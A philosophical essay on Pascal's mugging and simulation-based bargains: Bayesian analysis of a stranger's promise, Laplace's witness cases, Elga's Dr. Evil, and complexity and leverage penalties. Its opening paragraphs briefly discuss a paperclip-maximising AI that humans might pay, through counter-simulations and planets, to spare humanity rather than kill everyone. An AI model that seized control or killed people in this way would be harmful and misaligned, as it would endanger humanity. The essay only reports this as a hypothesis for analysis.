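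If the simulated AIs share the rival's goal, such as making paperclips, the rival loses nothing by giving them planets, since the planets become paperclips either way. But the gift also adds no paperclips to the total, so an AI that cares only about the total has no reason to count it. The planets that humans offer do add to the total. Bushnaq's counter-simulations therefore work best against an AI that cares about its own future and not just about how many paperclips exist.

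Bushnaq doubted that either side would need to run simulations. If Alice would almost certainly win a fight over a chocolate pie, Bob might negotiate a small share in proportion to his chance of winning, and simulating Alice would not increase that share. He worried that humanity's share might keep people alive for a year instead of a billion years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that even a tiny share should be enough, since about one part in 100 million of the expected resources would probably keep an AI from killing everyone. Soares expected other bidders as well, such as an AI that offered to make paperclips on two planets if the paperclip-maker would make staples on one. Matolcsi's answer covers this bidder only if the bidder values every planet equally. An AI that valued its first planet of staples much more than later ones might outbid the humans.

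The stone-stacker does care who receives the reward, because the goal is happy days for one particular person. Rival simulators could cancel a reward for stacking stones by promising the same person just as many days for leaving them alone. In the contest over Earth, we have some reason to expect humans to bid more, because they have more to lose. We know of nobody who would gain from a day of stacking stones or from preventing one, so we have no similar reason to expect either side to bid more.

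## What changes when someone delivers the request?

Suppose a stranger tells the stone-stacker that simulators run the world and promises a very long simulated life in return for one day of stacking stones. Before this, we had no good reason to think that simulators would reward people for stacking stones rather than for leaving them alone. The stranger's promise gives us one, and we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far it should move us from our prior to a new probability, the posterior.

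The stranger could be a real envoy from the simulators or a prankster. "Prankster" here covers anyone who would bring such a message without simulators behind it, including people who sincerely believe it. In the running example, simulators who reward odd acts have a probability of 0.1 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁴. Suppose that such simulators would send a stranger to this particular person with a probability of 10⁻⁴, and that a prankster would turn up with a probability of 10⁻² (these figures are illustrative too). Each of them also has to name an act, and each has a one in a million chance of naming stone-stacking. Then:

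P(real envoy who names stone-stacking) = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁴

P(prankster who names stone-stacking) = 10⁻² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸

The odds that the envoy is real are one to a million. The specificity factor appears in both lines and cancels, so the odds would be the same whether there were ten possible acts or a trillion. Multiplying by the 0.1 probability of follow-through gives a 10⁻⁷ probability of the reward, and the break-even promise falls from 270 million years to 10⁷ days, or about 27,000 years.

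The message makes the reward for stone-stacking 10,000 times more probable, but it hardly changes the probability that simulators who reward odd acts exist. Pranksters request stone-stacking equally often whether or not there are such simulators, and if the simulators exist, real envoys add only 1% to the number of these requests. The probability that the simulators exist therefore rises from 10⁻⁴ by a factor of about 1.01. The message mainly changes how that probability is divided among the possible acts, raising stone-stacking's share from a millionth to about a hundredth.

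Some simulators might send a stranger as a test and reward people who refuse. That possibility counts against stacking, as any other possible reward for refusing does. But people who ask for something usually want it, so unless simulators are very unlike us, the message favours stacking.

### Numbers and white balls

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the same cancellation in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. Someone draws one number from an urn containing a thousand, and a witness who lies one time in ten announces number 79. The probability that 79 was drawn and the witness reported it truthfully is 1/1000 × 9/10, or 9/10,000. The probability that another number was drawn and the witness lied by picking 79 from the 999 wrong answers is 999/1000 × 1/999 × 1/10, or 1/10,000. Given the announcement, the probability that 79 was drawn is therefore 9/10, the same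 as the witness's general reliability.

The result is very different if the urn contains 999 black balls and one white ball, and the same witness reports a white ball. A witness who sees a black ball and lies about it can only say it was white, so the probability of a false report of white is now 999/10,000. The probability that the ball was white is then 9/1008, or less than 1%. With one white ball in a million, that probability is about one in 110,000.

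The stranger's message combines the two cases. The choice of act is like the number, because a false messenger has as many acts to choose from as a real one. The claim that simulators reward odd acts at all is like the white ball. Its low prior does not cancel, because every prankster who delivers this sort of message has to make that claim.

Such a silly request does not necessarily make the messenger less believable. The philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that a sufficiently improbable report is reason enough to doubt the person who makes it. In *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, McGrew (2025) replies that this depends on why the report is improbable. A low prior that comes only from having many equal alternatives does not count against the witness. In McGrew's example, a witness with a 75% chance of telling the truth announces the winner of a fair lottery with 100 tickets.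 The probability that the announced ticket won rises from 1% to 75%, and the witness remains 75% reliable.

Stone-stacking is improbable mainly in this way. It would count against the stranger only if pranksters were more likely than simulators to choose it.

### What the messenger gains

Cancellation fails when a false messenger has a reason to request that act rather than another. If the witness in Laplace's example has a stake in number 79, the chance that he names it when he lies rises from 1/999 to 1/9, and the probability that 79 came up drops from 90% to 7.5%.

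For the stone-stacker, the likelihood ratio compares how probable the message is if simulators reward the named act with how probable it is if they don't:

likelihood ratio = 1 + P(real envoy) / [P(prankster) × P(prankster names this act)]

The 1 accounts for the chance that a prankster happens to name the act that simulators actually reward. For stone-stacking, the ratio is 1 + 10⁻⁴ / (10⁻² × 10⁻⁶), or about 10,000.

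Now suppose the stranger asks for a wallet that is worth one happy day to its owner, as Bostrom's mugger did. Handing it over might be one of a million acts that simulators could request, but half of all people who invent such a story might ask for it. The request is practically no evidence, because a thief would make it too. The likelihood ratio is 1 + 10⁻⁴ / (10⁻² × 0.5), or 1.02, so the break-even promise is only 2% shorter than the 270 million years it was before anyone spoke.

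Nobody would make money by getting someone to stack stones for a day, but a prankster could film it. If one prankster in 1,000 chose stone-stacking, the likelihood ratio would be 11 and the break-even promise would be about 25 million years. Someone who had recently talked about stacking stones for simulators should be even more suspicious, since a friend who overheard might be playing the prank.

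### A second messenger

If two independent messengers name the same act, its specificity no longer cancels out but counts as evidence in their favour. Laplace considers two witnesses, one who tells the truth nine times in ten and another who does so seven times in ten. If both announce the same number from an urn of 100, the probability that they are right is 2079/2080. If the urn contains only two numbers, the probability falls to 21/22, because two liars could easily agree by accident. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann discuss a related pattern, "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in *Testimony* (2003). When several independent witnesses agree, a less plausible report can sometimes deserve more confidence than a more plausible one.

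The probability that two pranksters who have never met both approach the stone-stacker and name stone-stacking is 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸, or 10⁻¹⁶. The probability that simulators separately send two real envoys who do the same is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻¹⁸. The second visitor therefore improves the odds that the request is real from one in a million to one in a hundred, and the break-even promise falls to just under three years.

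That result assumes that the pranksters act independently. If one prankster in a hundred brings an accomplice, the probability that two strangers tell the same false story is 10⁻¹⁰, a million times higher than by coincidence. If simulators who send one envoy also send a second one time in a hundred, the odds that the story is true return to one in a million, so the second stranger provides no further evidence. Accomplices are much more plausible than a coincidence, so a second stranger should not persuade anyone who can't rule them out.

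### Hunches, strangers and windows

A request could also arrive without a human messenger. For example, Bostrom says that a pop-up window announcing "YOU ARE LIVING IN A COMPUTER SIMULATION" and inviting the reader to click for details would show that we are in a simulation. He gives much less weight to people's reports of "glitches" in the world. We should expect such reports even if nobody is simulating us, because people hallucinate, misremember, deceive themselves and commit fraud.

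The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often the same experience occurs without simulators. The table below is based on two assumptions: simulators who reward odd acts would use each channel with a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the acts requested in real and false messages come from the same set of a million. The figures for false messages are guesses.

| How the request arrives | Chance of a false one | Odds that it is real | Break-even promise |
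|---|---|---|---|
| A private hunch | 1 in 10 | 1 to 10 million | 270,000 years |
| A stranger's word | 1 in 100 | 1 to 1 million | 27,000 years |
| A window that one person sees | 1 in a million | 1 to 100 | just under 3 years |
| A window that a whole town sees and films | 1 in 10 billion | 100 to 1 | 10 days |

The figure for a hunch is usually too high. Someone who has spent a week wondering whether to stack stones is far more likely to have a hunch about stacking them than about any other act. If half of this person's false hunches would be about stacking stones, the likelihood ratio is 1.002, which makes the hunch even weaker evidence than the thief's request for a wallet.

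A private window is better evidence, but a person who sees one could still be dreaming, ill or drugged. A window that a whole town films leaves few ordinary explanations. Yudkowsky later imagined a mugger who opens the sky, which would have a similar effect. Nearly all the remaining doubt is then about whether the simulators will keep their promise. If the chance that they will is 0.1, the break-even promise cannot fall below ten days, however convincing the message is, because the window shows only that simulators made the request. Bostrom mentions that simulators could also lift a person into their own level of reality, which would at least show that they could provide a life outside the simulation.

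### Dr. Evil's duplicate

The philosopher Adam Elga's 2004 paper, *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, describes a case that leaves no doubt about the sender. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon and is about to destroy the Earth. He receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF), which he knows never sends false or misleading messages. The PDF has just made a duplicate of Dr. Evil, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation. Dup is reading the same letter, and his experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's at every moment. If, within ten minutes, Dup acts as Dr. Evil would to deactivate the battlestation and surrender, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

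Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates. Before the letter arrived, he might have planned to ignore any such threat because he was certain that he was Dr. Evil. Elga argues that once he has read it, he should think he is exactly as likely to be Dup as Dr. Evil, and should surrender.

The PDF certainly exists, wants this act and will do what it says, so only the first factor in the stone-stacker's chain is still in doubt. Elga puts the probability that the reader of the letter is Dup at one half. If the reader is Dr. Evil, surrendering means giving up his plans. If he is Dup, he loses nothing real by surrendering and will be tortured if he refuses. Since the two are equally likely, he should surrender if torture would be worse than losing his plans. The stake doesn't need to be astronomical because it doesn't have to offset a tiny probability. A stone-stacker with a one in two chance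 of being rewarded would need a promise of only two days.

The letter also lets the PDF influence a place it cannot reach. Simulators who want to affect choices outside their simulation have the same motive. But Dr. Evil, unlike the stone-stacker, knows who is trying to influence him and why.

### Elga's argument for one half

Elga's "Indifference" principle applies to people in the same world whose situations are subjectively indistinguishable. Someone who is sure of being one of them should be equally confident of being each one. The principle does not apply across different possible worlds. Elga calls it absurd to think that we must give a world in which we are brains in vats the same probability as the ordinary one. Dr. Evil has to take seriously the possibility that he is Dup because he is confident that Dup exists.

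Elga mentions philosopher Hartry Field's story about a maintenance man who is dusting brains in vats and notices that their experiences come from a program labelled "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that some of the brains are in states just like his own, he should wonder whether he is one of them, and if there are very many such brains, he should be confident that he is. The label gives him much the same information as Bostrom's window, although nobody meant it as a message to him.

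Dr. Evil might object that he remembers growing up as Dr. Evil and should trust his memory. Elga answers with the example of O'Leary, who is spending the night in the trunk of a car. O'Leary knows that he will wake at one o'clock, forget it, and wake again at two. When he wakes at one, he remembers no earlier waking, but he would remember none at two either, so this gives him no reason to think it is one o'clock. In the same way, Dr. Evil's memories of his childhood give him no reason to think he isn't Dup, because Dup has the same memories.

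This shows only that Dr. Evil should be uncertain. To get to exactly one half, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps and also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. The toss has no effect on the duplication. The person who wakes could be Al or the duplicate, and the coin could have landed either way. Elga makes three claims about this person's beliefs:

1. The probability of heads is 10%.
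2. If he is Al, the probability of heads is still 10%.
3. If he learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, the probability of heads is still 10%.

Let a be his probability of being Al. By the first two claims, "Al and heads" has a probability of 0.1a and "duplicate and tails" has a probability of 0.9(1 − a). The third claim then says:

0.1a / [0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)] = 0.1

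This is true only if a is one half.

To defend the third claim, which is the controversial one, Elga supposes that the researchers let only one of the two wake and leave the other in a coma. Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Whoever wakes therefore knows what the third claim assumes he learns. If he trusted his memories of being Al, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads. But Al knew before he went to sleep that whoever woke would have those memories. Elga concludes that the person who wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a probability of 10%.

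Elga is "not entirely comfortable" with telling Dr. Evil to surrender. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, all in his subjective state, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. With 100 such brains and one Dup, he would be about 98% likely to be one of the brains and should refuse to surrender. The PDF could respond by making thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil could then make millions. Elga dislikes the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on this "brain race". Rival simulators could compete for the stone-stacker in the same way by running copies that they reward for refusing.

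### Objections to one half

Elga's defence of the third claim seems to assume what he is trying to prove. Suppose the person who wakes starts out 90% confident that he is Al. "Al and heads" then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and "duplicate and tails" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. When he learns that one of these is true, his probability of heads should rise from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he was already evenly divided about who he is. Elga could take the third claim as an undefended premise, but someone who doubts the even division has little reason to accept it. Equal confidence may still be a sensible default for someone with no evidence either way, and Dr. Evil would then have the same reason to surrender, but the coin toss does not show that he would be irrational to divide his confidence differently.

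In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), the philosopher Brian Weatherson also objects to the default. He distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A roulette player has good reason to give each slot the same definite probability, but nobody has comparable grounds for a precise probability of a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks Dr. Evil's question about who he is involves uncertainty, like the nuclear attack, and that Elga's principle turns ignorance into a precise guide to action. Treating the two possibilities alike requires only giving them the same range of probabilities, which could be 0.4 to 0.6, or even 0 to 1.

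Weatherson uses a horse race to apply this to the coin. Mack rolls a die and bets on the horse with that number in a six-horse race. Jane knows his method but knows nothing about the horses. At first, she thinks there is a one in six chance that the die landed on two. Then she hears Mack celebrating a win next door, so she knows that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won. Weatherson argues that because she has no definite probability for horse two winning, she no longer has one for the die. In the coma case, the coin is tied to who woke up, so its 10% probability becomes equally indefinite.

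Weatherson also finds a conflict when the number of duplicates has no limit. Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise, he releases Odysseus, makes two duplicates and rolls again. He then either tortures both or makes two duplicates of each, and so on. Anyone waiting for a roll seems to have a one in six chance of torture. But if the process stops at the first roll, Dr. Evil tortures the only Odysseus there is. If it stops at the second, he tortures two of three, and at the third, four of seven. He always tortures more than half, so Elga's principle seems to put the chance of torture above one half.

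Elga could resist the argument by rejecting the rule that if a probability is above one half for every possible number of duplicates, it must be above one half overall. Weatherson finds that rule more plausible than Indifference, but accepts that the argument is not decisive. The argument also has less force against the original case, in which the PDF has made exactly one duplicate.

Another objection draws on externalism about evidence, the view that a person's evidence can depend on facts about the world as well as on how things seem. The real Dr. Evil's evidence might then include the fact that he is on the moon, which Dup's could not. Weatherson notes that Elga must reject this view, but he does not consider that a devastating problem for Elga. In an earlier, similar dispute, Weatherson (2003) argued in *Are You a Sim?* that no reading of Bostrom's indifference principle supports the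 simulation argument, and Bostrom (2005) discussed externalism in his reply, *The simulation argument*.

Emily Adlam's case against self-locating probabilities applies to Dr. Evil and Dup because their experiences are identical, though it did not apply to the stone-stacker. On Adlam's view, rationality does not require Dr. Evil to put his chance of being Dup at one half.

Even so, Dr. Evil may not need a precise figure. Suppose his probability of being Dup is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. At 0.2, he is four times as likely to be Dr. Evil as to be Dup, so surrendering is better if torture would be more than four times as bad as losing his plans. It is then also better at every higher probability in the range. If the range goes down to zero, no threat of torture, however severe, makes surrendering better at every probability in it.

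## How many years could be promised, and does a larger promise become less believable?

So far, the stone-stacker's probability of reward has stayed the same however many years the simulators promise. But people usually trust a promise less as it gets bigger. If doubling the promise always halved its probability, the expected gain would never grow, so an offer of a million days that wasn't worth accepting wouldn't become worth accepting if the simulators promised more.

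### What the years would cost

Simulators might not have enough computing power to keep a very long promise. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. Scaling up from the retina gives only 10¹⁴. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built on known engineering principles, might perform 10⁴² operations a second.

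At the highest estimate of the brain's operations per second, simulating one day of life takes about 8.6 × 10²¹ operations. The table shows what simulating longer periods would require on the planet-sized computer.

| Promise | Operations needed | Share of the computer's time |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ days (270 million years) | 8.6 × 10³² | under a billionth of a second |
| 10¹⁸ days (2.7 quadrillion years) | 8.6 × 10³⁹ | about a hundredth of a second |
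| 10³⁶ days | 8.6 × 10⁵⁷ | about 270 million years |

The second row is the promise that Bostrom's mugger makes to Pascal. The table covers only the person's brain, but Bostrom expects the surroundings to add little computation, since simulators need to fill in only what people look at. Conscious companions would add more. If a happy life needed eight billion of them, 10¹⁸ days would take the computer about two years. If a realistic brain needed a million times more detail than Bostrom assumes, 10¹⁸ days for one person would take about two and a half hours.

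The memory requirement is feasible too. Human senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits a second, so a complete recording of 10¹⁸ days would fill about 9 × 10³⁰ bits. Bostrom cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer at the limits of physics could store about 10³¹ bits.

Time is a bigger difficulty, because a life has to run in order. Simulators couldn't finish 10¹⁸ days in a hundredth of a second by using the whole planet at once. Bostrom mentions a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube, excluding cooling and power supply, that would perform 10²¹ instructions a second. If one instruction counts as one operation, it could run a brain at 10,000 times normal speed. The stone-stacker's 270 million years would then take 27,000 years to deliver, and the mugger's 2.7 quadrillion years would take 270 billion. Simulators would need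 very little of their computing power for this, but they would have to keep a small machine running for longer than any human institution has lasted, which is a reason to lower the follow-through figure for longer promises.

These estimates rely on the physics we observe. Bostrom points out that the simulators' physics may or may not resemble ours, and his FAQ adds that it might allow vastly more powerful computers. A promise too large for our universe would be less believable, because only simulators with different physics could keep it. But the probability need not keep falling as the promise grows further. If one in a thousand of the simulators who make such promises had unlimited computing power, and they were as honest as the rest, limits on computing could never reduce the probability by more than a factor of a thousand.

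### The complexity penalty

Under a complexity penalty, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its prior. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) notes that this penalty is less severe than it sounds, because anyone who flips a coin 20 times and writes down the results ends up believing in a sequence whose prior was about one in a million.

A stranger with power over our simulation takes many bits to describe, because the description has to cover the stranger's mind as well as the outer universe. Yudkowsky compares this with explaining lightning by Thor, who sounds simpler than the equations of electromagnetism, though a program that simulated his mind would be much longer. If the stranger's story takes more than 332 bits to describe, its prior is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and even an offer to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives is worth less than one life in expectation.

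Bostrom's mugger promises far less, only 10¹⁸ days, which sixty bits of improbability are enough to offset. Yudkowsky would put the chance that a random person runs our simulation at less than one in 10¹⁸. The expected reward is then less than one day, so Pascal should keep his wallet.

That figure seems too low for anyone who takes the simulation hypothesis seriously. Suppose there is a 10% chance that we are simulated, and that one simulation in a thousand contains a single simulator in disguise among eight billion people. The chance that a given stranger is the simulator is then about 10⁻¹⁴, or 10,000 times Yudkowsky's upper limit. If one in a thousand of these simulators would keep a promise of 10¹⁸ days, the promise would have an expected value of about 12 days, so Pascal should pay.

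The complexity penalty also depends on the length of a number's description, which can have little to do with the number's size. A typical 18-digit number takes about 60 bits to write down, so including it in a hypothesis lowers the probability by about as much as it raises the reward. But 10¹⁸ is a 1 followed by 18 zeros, which takes far fewer bits to describe. Suppose ten extra bits can lengthen a promise from 10¹¹ days to 10¹⁸. The probability then falls about a thousandfold while the reward grows ten-million-fold, so a stone-stacker who was breaking even would now expect to gain nearly 10,000 days.

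To offset a promise as large as a googolplex, the hypothesis would have to take more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits to describe. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But a googolplex can be defined in one line, so the actual description is far shorter than that. Yudkowsky concludes that the serious problem begins with numbers built by exponentiating twice. He thinks Bostrom's version, which involves only 10¹⁸ days, misses the problem he had in mind.

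A penalty on computing time would do better. Every promised day takes about the same number of operations, so a prior inversely proportional to the total would fall as fast as a long promise grew. Yudkowsky considered such a rule in a 2007 post and called it "a hack that solves the problem", but doubted that it was true. The penalty would also suggest that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, which takes less computing than real galaxies, and it would make a rough simulation of one person's mind more probable than a world of real quantum physics. The stone-stacker would then have good reason to doubt a long reward, but also much more reason to believe in simulators.

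### The leverage penalty

Hanson suggested another approach in response to the original mugging. As *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* explains it, a person who could decide the fate of 20 quadrillion people would be in an extraordinary position, since nearly all of those people could have no such power. Yudkowsky calls the resulting rule a leverage penalty. If one person holds a button that decides what happens to a trillion others, someone who could be anyone in that world has about a one in a trillion chance of holding it. The prior for "my choice decides the fate of X people" should therefore be about 1/X. Multiplied by X lives, this comes to about one life whatever X is, so choosing a round number doesn't avoid the penalty.

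The objection is that a low enough prior can make a person impossible to persuade. Yudkowsky imagines a "Pascal's Muggle", named after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books, who refuses to pay a stranger five dollars to save a googolplex of lives. The stranger's clothes then turn into black robes full of tiny galaxies, and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky. The Muggle accepts that the stranger runs the simulation but remains certain that paying will not save a googolplex of people. Overcoming the prior would take about 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, but a brain receives only about a million bits a second from the eyes. The chance that the Muggle's neurons had rearranged themselves to fake the experience would always be greater than one in a googolplex.

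The same rule would interfere with ordinary science. A few days later, a colleague shows the Muggle some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The Muggle works out that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people if the equations are right. Humans alive today would then have far too much influence over the future, so the Muggle rejects the equations.

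Smaller numbers don't cause this trouble. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the penalty would make humanity's prior chance of being able to do anything about global warming only one in hundreds of billions or trillions, because a solution would affect so many future people. Yudkowsky's answer to a larger case also works here. He supposes, as a deliberately rough figure, that the galaxies within our reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. The roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived would then have a prior of about 10⁻⁶⁸ of being the ones who decide whether that future happens. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room on Earth supplies far more, provided that few beings elsewhere have the same experiences.

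Yudkowsky also found a partial fix for the Muggle's reasoning. Suppose the burning sky is a billion times more probable if the stranger is telling the truth. The probability that he will save X people then rises from 1/X to about a billion divided by X, so the expected value of his offer is about a billion lives. The Muggle should pay, and a much larger promise would not change the offer's value, which now depends on the strength of the evidence. Yudkowsky still found this "a bit suspicious", because the Muggle pays while remaining almost certain that the stranger is lying.

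Yudkowsky would prefer to admit that the prior had been wrong. If he had given a claim a one in a quadrillion chance and then saw billion-to-one evidence for it, the usual calculation would raise that to one in a million. He would instead question how he had arrived at one in a quadrillion. The stranger can't get the same result by asking him to imagine the sky opening, because he would revise his prior only after seeing it happen. This is sensible advice for people who make mistakes, but it doesn't tell them how much to revise their priors, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that this part of the proposal is underspecified.

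A leverage penalty alone is also not enough. If saving X people has a probability of 1/X, each of the infinitely many possible values of X adds one expected life, so the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty, which should keep the total finite.

A commenter on his post described a case that even the leverage penalty may not handle. Someone runs a vast series of simulations and offers a few people in each one a deal. For five dollars, he will keep one dust speck out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. In such a world, perhaps one person in a billion really does have enormous influence, so the chance of being one of them is far higher than one in a googolplex. The leverage penalty assumes that influence over so many people must be much rarer than one in a billion.

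The penalty depends on how many people a choice affects, so it gives the stone-stacker no reason to doubt a longer promise. The promised years all go to one person, and no one else's fate depends on the stones. The same is true of Bostrom's Pascal, who is buying happy days for himself.

### A probability that falls with the promise

According to the forum post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, the philosopher Peter Baumann replied to Bostrom that Pascal's probability should depend on how much the mugger offers. The post objects that the mugger would use the same magic for any number of days. Pascal mainly doubts that the magic exists, and the length of the promise doesn't affect that doubt.

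A commenter replied with an example in which Pascal gives the mugger a one in 10³⁰ chance of having magical powers and keeping any promise he makes. If the mugger then offers to do an easy card trick, Pascal should put the chance that he will do it at about 0.8, so one probability can't cover every promise. The post's author answered that a card trick doesn't need magic. Both points seem right. Belief should fall steeply between promises that ordinary people can keep and promises that only a simulator could keep. Beyond that point, the same computer can deliver a thousand simulated years or a million, so there is less reason for belief to keep falling.

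*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that the probability can't have a minimum above zero. Its reason is that the mugger might offer any of infinitely many numbers, and infinitely many positive probabilities have no sensible total. This confuses two kinds of probability. The chances that the mugger will *offer* each number can't add up to more than one, but the chances that he would *keep* each promise if he made it can, because each one assumes a different promise. If there were a one in a quadrillion chance that he has unlimited power and perfect honesty, the chance that he would keep any given promise would be at least that high.

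The size of a promise can still be evidence that it is false. A liar can name a huge number as easily as a small one, while simulators who mean to keep their promise have little reason to offer more than they need to. Suppose half of all pranksters would promise 10¹⁸ days or more, but only one in a thousand real envoys would. When the stranger names 10¹⁸ days, the chance of reward falls 500-fold, from the earlier one in 10 million to one in 5 billion. The break-even promise rises from 27,000 years to about 14 million, but the stranger is offering 2.7 quadrillion years, so the offer still looks excellent. It would stop being worth accepting only if real envoys were about 100 billion times less likely than pranksters to promise so much.

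Hiller and Hasan test what happens when Pascal does give a probability that falls with the promise. He tells the mugger that the chance of receiving x promised days is:

P(x) = 1 / [10⁶ × (x + 1,000)]

No promise is then worth more than a millionth of a day, or about a tenth of a second. The mugger asks Pascal to guess how many days he will promise, and Pascal assigns a probability of 1/2ˣ to a promise of x days.

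The mugger then says that whenever he promises x days, his Boss will have 2ˣ other muggers silently promise Pascal the same. This cancels the 1/2ˣ in Pascal's guess. Every large value of x now adds about a millionth of a day, so the total grows without limit. Pascal gives the story about the Boss only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion, but dividing an infinite total by 1,000 quadrillion leaves it infinite. He then replaces x with 2ˣ in his formula, and the total becomes tiny. The mugger complains that Pascal chose the new formula just to avoid paying, and Pascal admits it.

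Pascal sees four options, all of them bad:

1. He can give a probability that never falls below some minimum, and the mugger will promise enough to outweigh it.
2. He can let the probability fall as fast as the reward grows, and the many possible promises can still add up to an unlimited expected value. The St. Petersburg game has the same problem. Its prize doubles with each head before the first tail, so every possible run of heads adds the same amount.
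3. He can let the probability fall much faster and change the formula whenever the mugger thinks of something new, which is ad hoc.
4. He can refuse to give any probability, but then he has to explain why he gives probabilities for anything else.

Hiller and Hasan's Pascal eventually escapes by weighing the mugger's rewards against equally likely rewards for refusing. But the second option is stronger than the dialogue suggests. Pascal applied his formula to each mugger separately, although together they were promising x × 2ˣ days. If either all of them will keep their promises or none will, he can put that total into his original formula. Each possible promise is then again worth less than a millionth of a day, and so is the whole sum.

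*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* makes a similar mistake when it argues that the probability of a promise being kept shouldn't fall faster than the promised reward grows. If it did, a mugger who wants $20 could ask for a penny 2,000 times and promise a proportionally smaller reward each time. Each small promise would be much more believable, so a person might accept all of them after refusing the one large deal, even though the totals are the same. It concludes that the probability should fall exactly as fast as the reward grows. But someone who knows that all 2,000 offers come from the same mugger can judge them as one promise.

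These replies show that Pascal can use a falling probability without contradicting himself. He still needs a reason to choose a formula that falls towards zero over one that levels off.

### A bound on one's own years

The leverage penalty might supply that reason if we extend it from the people a choice affects to the years of one person's life. Yudkowsky's argument is about people, or points in a network of causes, so this is an extension of it. Suppose a person has L years of ordinary life before the reward and Y years after it. If the promise is true, a randomly chosen moment of that life falls before the reward with a probability of:

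L / (L + Y)

If the promise is false, every moment of the person's life comes before any reward. Finding oneself still in ordinary life is therefore evidence against the promise, and the evidence gets stronger as Y grows. Let q be the probability of the reward before taking this evidence into account. Then:

expected gain ≈ q × L / (L + Y) × Y

This is always less than q × L. (The exact calculation also divides by the total probability of being in ordinary life, but when q is small that is almost one.)

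After the stranger's message, the stone-stacker has a one in 10 million chance of reward. If L is 50 years, the expected gain is 79 seconds for a promise of another 50 years and about 156 seconds for 5,000 years. It never reaches three minutes, even for a googolplex of years. Stacking the stones takes a whole day, so no promise is long enough to make it worthwhile.

The bound affects better-supported offers much less. With 50 years of ordinary life, the expected gain can exceed one day if the probability before this adjustment is more than about one in 18,000. A pop-up window that only one person sees gave the stone-stacker a chance of about one in a thousand. At that probability, the break-even promise is just under three years before the adjustment, which adds only two months.

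This bound seems to give Pascal the protection he needed, but it relies on a doubtful assumption. Bostrom distinguishes his indifference principle, which applies when we have no information about which group we belong to, from the premise of the Doomsday argument, which he calls much stronger and more controversial. The Doomsday argument treats us as a random sample of everyone who will ever live, even though we already know which century we are in. The bound depends on a similar premise, because the stone-stacker already knows that the reward hasn't started.

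The same reasoning can give strange results in medicine. Suppose trials show that a treatment has a 90% chance of extending life from 80 years to 8,000. If it works, only 1% of a patient's life comes before the extra years. A patient who hasn't reached those years would then have to lower the chance of success from 90% to about 8%. Most people would trust the trials, and I think they would be right.

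The bound also requires the stone-stacker to treat the decision as evidence about the simulators. The extra years exist only if the person stacks the stones, so someone certain to refuse would expect to be in ordinary life even if the simulators are honest, and the chance of an honest offer stays at one in 10 million. For someone certain to stack, a long enough promise cuts that chance almost to zero. But stacking the stones can't cause the simulators to be less honest. If the stone-stacker starts out equally likely to stack or refuse, and considers only what stacking would cause, the chance that the offer is honest falls by no more than about half, and the break-even promise is at most about 55,000 years.

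The bound disappears if someone who accepts the random-moment reasoning also applies the self-indication assumption to moments of life. This assumption favours worlds with more observers like oneself, so here it favours longer lives. With L = 50 and Y = 27,000, a true promise gives the person 541 times as many moments as a false one, which multiplies the odds that the promise is true by 541. But if the promise is true, only one moment in 541 comes before the reward, so being at such a moment divides the odds by 541. The two factors cancel for any L and Y. The probability therefore stays at one in 10 million, the break-even promise returns to 27,000 years, and a promise of 10¹⁸ days has an expected value of 100 billion days.

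## Is a small chance of a large finite reward worth the cost?

Someone can accept that a stranger's promise of 10¹⁸ days has an expected value of 100 billion days and still refuse to spend a day on it. They may have a better use for the day, or counting the promised years may overstate their value. Expected value may also be a poor guide when chances are this small.

### Betting as if in base reality

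While writing *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, Matolcsi thought he was probably in a small simulation with nobody else in it. His best guess was that simulators wanted to know how young civilisations think about simulations, so they would run many copies of anyone who started thinking about the subject, then keep one and end the rest. He thought there was a decent chance he would see a message of thanks in the sky before his own copy ended.

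Yet Matolcsi would have declined a $100 bet with a friend on whether the message would appear. Money is worthless to someone whose simulation is about to end, and in a small simulation run for fun it affects only the game. In base reality, it could help humanity avoid extinction and go on to control vast resources. He therefore weights each possibility by both its probability and how much his choice matters there. If he is nine times as likely to be in a simulation as in base reality, but money does 1,000 times as much good in base reality, base reality gets about 99% of the weight.

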